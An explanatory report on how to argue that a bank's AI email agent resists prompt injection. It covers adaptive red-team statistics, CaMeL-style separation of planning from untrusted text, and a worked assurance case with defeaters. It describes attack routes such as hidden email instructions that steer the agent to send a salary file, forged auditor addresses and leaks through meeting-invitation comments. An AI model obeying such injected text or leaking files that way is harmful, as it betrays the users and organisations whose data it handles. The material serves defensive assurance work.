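An attacker may learn from each failed attempt. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure adds one percentage point to the chance of the next. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 43%, compared with under 10% if the chance stays at 1%. The bank's own logs may not reveal this learning, because an attacker could practise on another copy of the product and send the bank only the final version of the email.

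The limit of 3/*n* fails for a different reason. It covers only attacks drawn from the same pool as the test attacks, and an adapting attacker deliberately looks outside that pool. An email found that way may succeed close to 100% of the time. CAISI measured attack success rates of 11% and 81% on the same model in the same workspace environment. This fits the pattern Vassilev and colleagues describe, in which defences that look strong soon fail against new kinds of attack.

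A test with a very large number of trials may contain few independent ones. Help Net Security reports a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, who ran two automated attack tools against a small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that neither had seen. These attacks hijacked 19 of 40 tasks for the copy trained on the larger collection and 11 for the other copy. The test was small and used tasks chosen because they were vulnerable, though three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition, because the tools tend to reword an attack that works instead of finding a new one.

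The same problem affects a developer who reports 3,000 failed attacks. If the attacks are rewordings of ten ideas, and each idea fails for the same reason however it is worded, the developer has only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 26% instead of 0.1%. The developer should therefore report how many different kinds of attack the testers tried.

PIPETTE, a training method from the same researchers, rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and teaches the agent to check each action against the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their attacks for around 250 tries succeeded on up to four of the 40 vulnerable tasks (10%). The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap. One of the trained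 models also completed 64.95% of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before training. That difference of three tasks is too small to show an improvement, but the lack of a drop suggests that the agent hadn't become safe by refusing to work.

An adaptive test has limits too. If skilled testers who knew the defences spent four weeks attacking the email agent and failed, that is much better evidence than a replayed benchmark, but it doesn't put a statistical limit on what somebody else might find in the fifth week. The claim should therefore include who attacked, what they knew, how long they had and how often they succeeded.

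### Keeping strangers' text away from the plan

Since nobody can be sure that a model will resist the next attack, some designers start from the assumption that it won't. One such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 and *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends. Suppose the user asks the email agent to send the auditors this month's salary file, using the address in their latest email. The agent would work as follows:

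1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program: fetch the auditors' latest email, extract the address, find the file, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second model that can't call any tools. This model returns a value, and the interpreter stores it as a variable.
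4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The label on the salary file might name the payroll staff and the auditors' known address.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, the values going into it and their labels. It then allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. Simon Willison had already proposed separating the two models this way. With the models separated, an attacker can still corrupt a value. If someone forges an email from the auditors, the second model may return the forger's address, and the program will put it in the send call, just as the user asked. The labels let the policy block that call, because they show that the address came from an email and isn't among the permitted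 readers of the salary file.

Microsoft's FIDES is a similar design that also controls where information may flow. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect injection deterministically. This means the same call with the same labels always gets the same answer, so repeating a refused attack doesn't make it more likely to succeed. However, an attacker who found a mistake in the labels or the policy could exploit it every time.

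*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. If the sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected agent can still send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each tool call and where its data came from, so it can allow one email and block another. It also works when the developer can't retrain the model or look inside it, as is usual when a company rents its model.

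### What the separation leaves out

The guarantee covers actions and data flows, but an attacker can still influence what the user reads. If the user asks for a summary, the second model has to read the stranger's email, and the email can make the summary false without any tool call breaking the policy. The user may then make a bad payment by hand.

The planning model also treats everything the user types as trusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's message containing an attack into the request, the attack reaches the one model that was supposed to be shielded from it. The developer could add a labelled field for pasted text, but it would only help if users put the text there.

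The policy can also contain mistakes, as with any check against the bank's own rules. Somebody at the bank has to decide who may read what, and update those decisions when staff leave or the auditors move.

The code is also harder to verify than the diagram suggests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that plans are written in a restricted version of Python in which variables can change type while the program runs, errors can redirect execution, and programs can inspect and alter themselves. These features make it difficult to analyse a plan in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, such as "Never send a file after reading a stranger's email". Software can then check a plan against these rules before running it.

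OpenAI tested a policy that told models to ask permission before risky actions, using simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced the rate of data leaks by GPT-5.6 Sol from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra leaked less, and its rate hardly changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests measured mistakes more than injections, but they show the difference between asking a model to stop and having code that stops it. Because the model can ignore such an instruction, the instruction supports a resistance claim at most.

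### What it costs in completed tasks

CaMeL works best when the user's request determines the steps. A request like "Deal with this morning's mail" doesn't, because whether an email needs a reply, a file or a payment depends on its contents, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. The developer can prepare a branch for each common type of email, such as proposing a time when the second model, which reads the email, identifies a meeting request. Emails that fit no branch go back to the user. An ordinary agent would have handled some of these correctly, and those count as lost tasks.

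The policy also refuses some legitimate requests. If the auditors really have moved, it blocks their new address as it would a forger's. The user can approve the exception, but frequent approval requests bring back the problem of users approving by habit.

The share of tasks the agent can no longer complete depends on the bank's mail and on how strict the policy is. The developer can get a first estimate by running AgentDojo's user tasks with and without the separation and comparing how many the agent completes. The bank would learn more by doing the same with a sample of its own correspondence, including the awkward emails. A 20% drop in completed tasks might be acceptable for an assistant in the payroll department but not for one that answers customers.

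### Which claims can use these results

The best evidence for a claim that the email agent resists prompt injection is an adaptive test of that agent with its own tools, safeguards and instructions. The published rates for models are background evidence, which can justify choosing one model over another when the gap is as wide as 2.3% against 94.3%. But none of the tests used this agent, and the rate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on what it was doing.

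Opus 5's 0.2% is below the 1% that the sample claim allows, but that claim concerns an outsider who knows the defences, while the benchmark replays attacks that people wrote for earlier contests. The figure therefore supports only a narrower claim about those attacks. A high attack success rate is easier to use as evidence. If attackers often succeed against the model in a similar setting, a reviewer can cite that as a defeater, and the developer has to explain why the email agent would do better.

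Even a very low attack success rate doesn't establish a containment claim, because emails that fail to change the model's output never test the code that limits what that output can do. Evidence for a design like CaMeL has to come from a review of the interpreter, labels and policy, and from tests in which the testers dictate the model's output. High success rates do help justify the effort of building a containment layer.

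### How quickly the results go out of date

A resistance result applies to the model the testers attacked, so it goes out of date as soon as the developer switches to another one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and the card for Opus 5 came out eight weeks later, on 24 July. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) less than 11 weeks later, on 17 November. Both gaps are shorter than the three months between AIUC's technical tests.

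Newer models have mostly done better on these benchmarks, but a developer can't count on that. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the GPT-6.2 card, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both new models after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". These regressions show that an update can weaken a model's resistance to attack while improving its other abilities, though they involved jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get past a model's refusals, rather than prompt injection.

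A result can also go out of date while the agent stays the same. Gray Swan held rounds of its injection contest in April, June, July and August 2026, and each gave attackers a chance to find something new. Benchmarks can also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well for the tests to distinguish them. A developer should therefore date a resistance claim, name the model version and repeat the adaptive test whenever the model changes, with some new attacks each time.

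A containment claim that relies only on code can still hold after the developer changes the model. The policy that blocks the agent from sending the salary file applies whichever model the agent uses. The claim needs another review when the developer adds a tool, gives the agent a memory, edits the policy or lets a model make a decision that code used to make.

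## An assurance case for an email agent, worked through

A developer whose code blocks the salary file still has to convince the bank that the block works. If the developer has just paid for a conformity assessment, it will be tempted to use the shortest argument it can.

### The argument from conformity

The short argument runs as follows:

1. The agent conforms to EN 304 223.
2. Systems that conform to EN 304 223 withstand adversarial attacks.
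3. Prompt injection is an adversarial attack.
4. Therefore the agent withstands prompt injection.

The conclusion follows logically from the three premises, so any fault must be in a premise. The premise about prompt injection is sound, because a hidden instruction in an email fits ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack.

The other two premises depend on what "withstand" means in provision 5.1.2-2. Suppose a strict auditor accepts an agent only if attackers who know its defences rarely succeed. Conforming systems then withstand attacks by definition, but the auditor can't establish that this agent conforms until someone has attacked it and counted the successes. The argument is therefore circular, and the developer might as well cite the test directly.

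Now suppose the auditor is lenient and accepts a design document that names the attack and describes some measure against it. Conformity is then easy to establish, but it no longer implies that a system withstands attacks. The developer who added one sentence to the agent's instructions and tried ten injections would also conform. To support the premise, somebody would have to run adaptive attacks on a sample of conforming agents, and the standard is too new to have such a record.

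The argument looks convincing only if the reader takes "withstand" in a lenient sense when checking conformity and in a strict sense when reading the conclusion.

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes how European safety regulators stopped treating compliance with prescriptive codes as the norm and instead required developers and operators to argue that their own systems were acceptably safe. The developer of the email agent can make the same kind of argument about the agent.

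### The claim and its setting

The better argument starts with a claim about the product. The agent's version numbers and test results here are fictional, but a real developer could build the same case:

*While the bank runs version 4.2 of the email agent in the agreed set-up, no message from a third party can cause the contents of the user's private files to leave the user's account through the agent.*

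The agreed set-up and the attacker need defining, because the claim would be false without some limits:

- The agent has three tools. One reads the inbox, one searches and opens files, and one sends plain-text messages without attachments.
- The attacker can email the user any number of times, knows how the agent works and can practise on another copy. The attacker doesn't have the user's password or access to the bank's servers.
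- Private files are the documents in the user's folders. The claim doesn't cover the mailbox, so it doesn't protect a copy of the salary file that a colleague once attached to an email.
- The claim doesn't cover false summaries, even if one persuades the user to send a file by hand.

The main safeguard is a lock written in ordinary code. It disables the send tool for the rest of the session once the search tool has returned anything, even a list of file names. The software starts a new session for each email, with no text carried over, so a search for one email doesn't stop the agent from answering the others. The lock applies no matter who wrote the text the agent has read, so an attacker gains nothing by forging a colleague's address.

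This prevents the agent from doing some useful work for the bank. It can't send the auditors their monthly file or reply to a customer whose question requires looking something up in a document. The user has to send those messages.

A more selective check might recover some of these tasks. *ARGUS* (2026) proposes an auditor that checks whether a complete chain of harmless causes supports each action that would change something, and reports a better balance of security and usefulness than existing defences. But an auditor that interprets text would need its own adaptive tests, like any detector, whereas the lock depends only on whether a search has taken place.

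### Four subclaims and their evidence

The case has one subclaim of each type:

- Containment: in the design, file contents can't leave the account through the agent, whatever the model outputs.
- Safeguard: the lock and the other restrictions work on the bank's system as the design specifies.
- Resistance: an outsider who knows the defences gets the agent to attempt to send file contents in at most 1% of attempts.
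- Management: before any change that could make one of these claims false, the developer and the bank check that claim again.

If the containment and safeguard subclaims are both true, the top claim must be true. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends building cases from deductive steps like this one. In many existing cases, the subclaims only make the claim above them likely, and the reader can't tell what is missing. If a developer can't make a step deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby want the gap acknowledged and given special attention.

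The resistance subclaim is a second line of defence, and the top claim doesn't depend on it. If the lock has an undiscovered flaw, an attacker who can rarely steer the model will rarely be able to exploit it. Resistance also gives some protection against harms the top claim doesn't cover, such as false summaries. The management subclaim adds nothing on the day of release, but it is needed to justify believing the other three subclaims a year later.

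The table shows where the published documents help. Vassilev and colleagues supply the NISTAML identifiers.

| Subclaim | Evidence | ETSI records | NIST classes and OWASP entries | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Analysis of every route out; tests in which testers dictate the tool calls | List of permissions (5.1.2-6); inventory of assets and their connections (5.2.1-1) | NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources; LLM06:2025, excessive agency | The lock, and proof that the list of routes is complete |
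| Safeguard | Code review; tests on the bank's own system | The bank's test before deployment (5.2.5-2); logs (5.4.2-1) | OWASP's advice to check every request in the receiving system | A specification precise enough for a test to fail |
| Resistance | Adaptive attacks on the whole agent | Developer's test report (5.2.5-1); independent testers' report (5.2.5-2.1) | NISTAML.015, LLM01 and ASI01, as sources of ideas for attacks | The attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts and the pass mark |
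| Management | Threat model; procedure for changes; minutes | Threat analysis (5.1.3-1), including changed settings (5.1.3-1.1) | The whole NIST index and both OWASP lists, as checks for omissions | A list of the changes that reopen each claim |

The case depends mainly on the parts in the last column. No provision, attack class or risk entry specifies locking the send tool after a search, clearing the prompt between sessions or accepting at most 1%. OWASP's advice on checking requests comes closest to the lock, but it leaves the choice of rule to the developer.

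### Four defeaters

Version 4.2 exists because reviewers showed that the case for version 4.1 failed. They found both kinds of defeater that Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence for a claim is inadequate, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

#### An unlisted channel

The developer had argued that file contents could leave only through the send tool. A reviewer noticed that the inbox tool could also accept meeting invitations and include a comment to the organiser. A tester dictated tool calls that opened an invitation from outside, searched for the salary file, opened it, and then accepted the invitation with the figures in the comment. The organiser received the figures, so the containment subclaim was false.

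Removing that function closed the leak, but the argument was still weak because it relied on someone having thought of every route. For a step like this, Bloomfield and Rushby require a separate "side claim" that the list of routes is complete, with its own evidence. The developer therefore changed the network settings so that the agent's software could connect only to named services, and gave it a read-only login for the inbox. An inspector can now check a short list of connections against the configuration.

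The list also included the model's supplier, which receives the text of every file the agent opens. A stranger's email can cause the agent to open a file, so the top claim was false as worded. The bank already had a contract with the supplier covering confidential text, and the developer amended the agreed set-up to count the supplier's service as part of the user's account. A bank without such a contract should reject the amendment.

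#### A user who approves everything

In version 4.1 the user could override the lock by approving a message. The developer's test showed that no message left without approval. A reviewer asked what would happen if the user approved every message, so the bank planted 40 harmless imitation attacks in volunteers' mail. The volunteers approved nine of the 40.

That result contradicted the "cannot" in the top claim. The developer could have weakened the claim to say that most such messages would fail, or redesigned the approval screen and repeated the experiment. Instead, the developer removed the override, so users now have to send the auditors' file themselves.

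#### A model update

The developer wants to move to a newer model soon after the test. The containment evidence carries over, but the resistance evidence doesn't.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar example, in which the program that judges test results was validated for the previous version of a system. Because the requirements have since changed slightly, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that without further information this validation has no value as evidence for the new version. Although the email agent's old and new models are closely related, the developer doesn't know which injections the update has made easier. It has to repeat the adaptive test or withdraw the resistance subclaim until it does.

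#### A test that was not adaptive

The developer's first evidence of resistance was a test in which all 500 stored injections failed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that evidence must distinguish between a claim and its opposite. An agent that resists skilled attackers would pass the developer's test, but so might one that resists only old attacks, like the model that CAISI's new attacks defeated.

The developer then hired three testers, gave them the design documents and a copy of the product, and let them adapt their attacks for four weeks. Two of their 1,000 attempts made the agent try to send file contents, and the lock stopped both. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate for attacks of those kinds is 0.63%. The developer kept the resistance subclaim and added the testers' time and methods to it.

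Practitioners sometimes count how many defeaters they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that gives this number and the total, so a developer who has resolved all four would write 4|4. The notation doesn't define how much confidence a count should give, and a developer could get to 24|24 by adding and resolving 20 trivial defeaters.

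It is more useful to ask who looked for the defeaters. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) criticizes current practice for confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and treating the case as paperwork. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that another team could write a countercase arguing that the top claim is false. For the email agent, that team would try to show that a message can make the agent leak a file, and like an attacker, it would need to find only one route.

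Some doubts will remain, such as whether the lock has an undiscovered bug. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case with residual doubts only if the developer has examined each one and made a conscious decision about it.

### Reasons to trust the evidence

The bank may believe the testers were skilled and still wonder whether they attacked the agent it is running. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, keep such questions out of the main argument. They divide a case into a safety argument, which contains only claims about the system and how it prevents harm, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument. When developers mix the two, they tend to include anything that might bear on safety, and a reviewer can easily miss a gap.

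The confidence argument should have a part for each assertion in the safety argument that subclaims are sufficient, that the description of the setting is right or that evidence supports a claim. For evidence, Hawkins and colleagues ask whether it is trustworthy and appropriate. The adaptive test is trustworthy if the testers did what their report describes, and appropriate if their attacks resemble those the bank will face.

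Most process evidence belongs in the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways in which a test can mislead, including testers who ignore the procedure, results that somebody corrupts before the analysis and a test of the wrong version. The ETSI baseline calls for records that address several doubts of this sort:

| Doubt about the adaptive test | Record that addresses it | Provision and force |
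|---|---|---|
| The testers attacked a different version | Version history; cryptographic hashes of model components | 5.2.1-2 and 5.2.4-1.2, shall |
| Somebody edited the agent's standing instructions after the test | Log of changes to prompts and settings | 5.2.4-3, should |
| The testers had a reason to let the agent pass | Contract and report from independent testers | 5.2.5-2.1, should |
| The bank's set-up differs from the one in the test | The bank's own test before deployment | 5.2.5-2, shall |
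| The lock has stopped working since the test | Log of searches and refused messages | 5.4.2-1, shall |

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the hash in the test report matches the hash of the model file on the bank's server, the bank has the model that was tested. A developer that rents its model over the internet has no file to check and must trust the supplier's version label. ETSI recommends that developers help operators deal with model changes, for instance by offering access to fixed versions.

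If the testers had succeeded in 400 of 1,000 attempts, these records would only make the bad result more credible.

Hawkins and colleagues call a gap in knowledge an "assurance deficit" and don't expect a developer to close every one. In their example, an insulin pump's assurance case relies on a design document that a word processor might have corrupted. They accept this doubt because nobody has reported such a fault and because tests of the pump would probably reveal an error in the document. By the same reasoning, the developer can accept some uncertainty about the supplier's version label in the containment argument, since the lock works with any model. For the resistance argument, the developer needs a firmer guarantee from the supplier, because an unannounced model change could make the test result irrelevant.

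*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) rejects the separate confidence argument, on the grounds that confidence in the conclusion follows once the developer has justified every premise and inference. The disagreement is mostly about how to lay out the case. Under either method, the version history has to support the claim that the bank runs the version the testers attacked.

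### Lessons from published cases for AI safeguards

Most published example safety cases for AI safeguards are about users who misuse a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Hired attackers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long each success takes. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many people seeking to cause harm would put in that much effort, and how much the assistant adds to the existing risk. The top claim is that the added risk stays below a stated threshold.

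The developer of the email agent can borrow much of this. Clymer and colleagues specify what makes the attackers' failures informative:

- The developer hires them for their skill at evading safeguards.
- It pays them well for succeeding, and they own no shares in the company.
- They have at least the information and resources that a real attacker would have.
- The developer doesn't train the system on their attacks, except through the routine patching that real attacks would also trigger.
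- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use, apart from any that the developer evaluates separately.

A bank can check these conditions against the contract and the test report. Measuring how long an attack takes also makes sense for prompt injection, because the bank can't work out from "two successes in 1,000 attempts" whether an attacker needs an afternoon or a month.

Clymer and colleagues allow the developer a month to respond when safeguards weaken, and that part of their example doesn't transfer to the email agent. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after someone publishes a method that defeats every safeguard, because a novice still has to work for weeks to cause harm. An injected agent could send a salary file in seconds. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their type of case is hard to justify when a few requests can do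 serious damage, and they leave for future work any harms that happen too fast for a response. This is a strong reason to base the email agent's case on containment, since the protection has to work during the first successful attack.

Their example also relies heavily on expert judgement. "Expert assessment" is the only evidence for several claims, including that the test requests are representative. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask whether the experts might have given the same assessment if the claim were false. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and say their risk estimate comes from a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

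*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of misuse case. An inability case argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability, while a control case argues that safeguards prevent its misuse. A developer can't make an inability case for the email agent's model, because a model that can search files and write replies can also leak a file. But the developer can make a similar case for the whole agent, because the lock prevents it from sending file contents even if the model outputs a request to send them.

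In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise published AI safety cases for relying too much on tests around the time of deployment. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. They want evidence from the whole life of a system, and warn against "paper safety", in which the case only serves to approve what the developer has already decided.

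This is the best argument for process evidence, and the email agent's case fits it reasonably well, because the developer chose the lock in response to a particular danger. But the argument based on conformity still fails, because Feakins and colleagues want records of how a developer identified and reduced specific hazards, and a certificate doesn't contain them.

### How much conformity should change the bank's mind

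A bank could replace the claim that every conforming agent withstands attacks with the weaker claim that conforming agents are more likely to withstand them. How much more likely depends on how often agents that don't withstand attacks also conform.

The following numbers are invented. Call an agent resistant if attackers who know its defences succeed in at most 1% of attempts. The bank starts out 50% confident that a supplier's agent is resistant. Suppose that 95% of resistant agents conform to the baseline, and so do 85% of the others. For any finding, Bayes' rule gives

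P(resistant | finding) = P(finding | resistant) × P(resistant) / P(finding)

For conformity, that is 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5), or about 53%. The table gives the same calculation for other findings, assuming that 80% of resistant agents and 10% of the others pass a demanding adaptive test.

| Finding | Share of resistant agents | Share of other agents | Ratio | Bank's confidence afterwards |
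|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforms | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Doesn't conform | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Passes the adaptive test | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Fails the adaptive test | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |

Conformity raises the bank's confidence by three percentage points, while non-conformity lowers it by 25. The bank learns more from a failed assessment than from a passed one because, with these numbers, nine in ten agents conform. If the agent has already passed the adaptive test, conformity raises the bank's confidence only from 89% to 90%, assuming the two findings are otherwise independent.

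The logarithm of the ratio is a measure of the weight of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good developed this measure from his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such measures because using them requires a developer to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

#### What would change the ratios

The value of conformity as evidence depends on whether and how anyone checks it. If ETSI's conformity specification required laboratories to attack the agent, perhaps only 30% of non-resistant agents would conform, and conformity would raise the bank's confidence to 76%. If every large customer demanded a declaration and nobody checked it, 99% of resistant agents and 98% of non-resistant agents might conform, which would leave the bank's confidence at 50%.

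An agent may fail ETSI's requirements because the developer didn't tailor its staff's security training to their jobs, or because it gave the agent permissions that the agent doesn't need. The excess permissions are much more worrying for prompt injection, so the bank should also check which provision the agent failed before lowering its confidence to 25%.

Tests vary just as much. If 95% of resistant agents and 70% of the others pass a run of stored injections, a pass raises the bank's confidence in its agent to only 58%.

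Process evidence affects the calculation by making a test result more relevant. Suppose the bank is only 75% sure that the testers attacked the version it is running, and that a test of any other version would tell it nothing. A passed adaptive test then raises its confidence to 79% instead of 89%:

0.75 × 0.89 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.79

If matching hashes make the bank 99% sure of the version, the figure rises to 88.5%. Without the test, the bank would have learned nothing about resistance from the hashes.

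#### How far to trust the numbers

An 89% result from a calculation like this is not a sound basis for approving an agent. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for quantifying confidence in assurance cases and found that each could give implausible results.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend their earlier rules for general use. One rule multiplied the confidence in each subclaim, so 20 subclaims at 95% each gave 36% for the top claim. A more cautious rule added up the doubts, so 20 doubts of 5% left no confidence. Both rules largely ignored how the argument fitted together. Two tests that address the same worry in different ways should increase confidence, but under the old rules each extra subclaim could only reduce it. Their new method accounts for how the subclaims relate, and they apply it only after checking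 the logic and looking for defeaters.

They still see a use for numbers. Different readings of "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion, and a stated probability might have helped prevent that failure. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that absolute values for higher-level claims mean little and are suitable only for comparisons. The invented figures here are meant for comparison, and they show why an adaptive test should count for far more than a declaration, even if the bank would have chosen different percentages.

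### The objection that baselines show only good housekeeping

Many provisions in a baseline concern training, inventories, plans and notices, and a company could satisfy those without making its agent any harder to attack. A sceptic could therefore conclude that meeting the baseline shows only that the company keeps its paperwork in order.

A defender of the baseline can reply that the provisions on permissions and testing concern the product, and the history of version 4.1 supports this. A full list of permissions would have included accepting meeting invitations, and a careful reader could have found the leak there before any tester did. The bank's own test before deployment gave it a chance to plant simulated attacks and count how many its staff approved.

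But version 4.1 could have conformed to the baseline despite the leak. Users want their agent to accept invitations, so the permission had a legitimate use, and a risk assessment could have rated its risk as low. The testing provisions also didn't require the bank to study its users' clicks. Somebody had to read the list with an attacker's aims in mind and design a test around the worst case.

The reply therefore holds if the bank receives the permissions list, the test reports and the version history, because it can put each under the subclaim it supports and look for defeaters. With only a statement that the agent conforms, the reply fails because the bank can't find the invitation function or tell whether the tests were adaptive.
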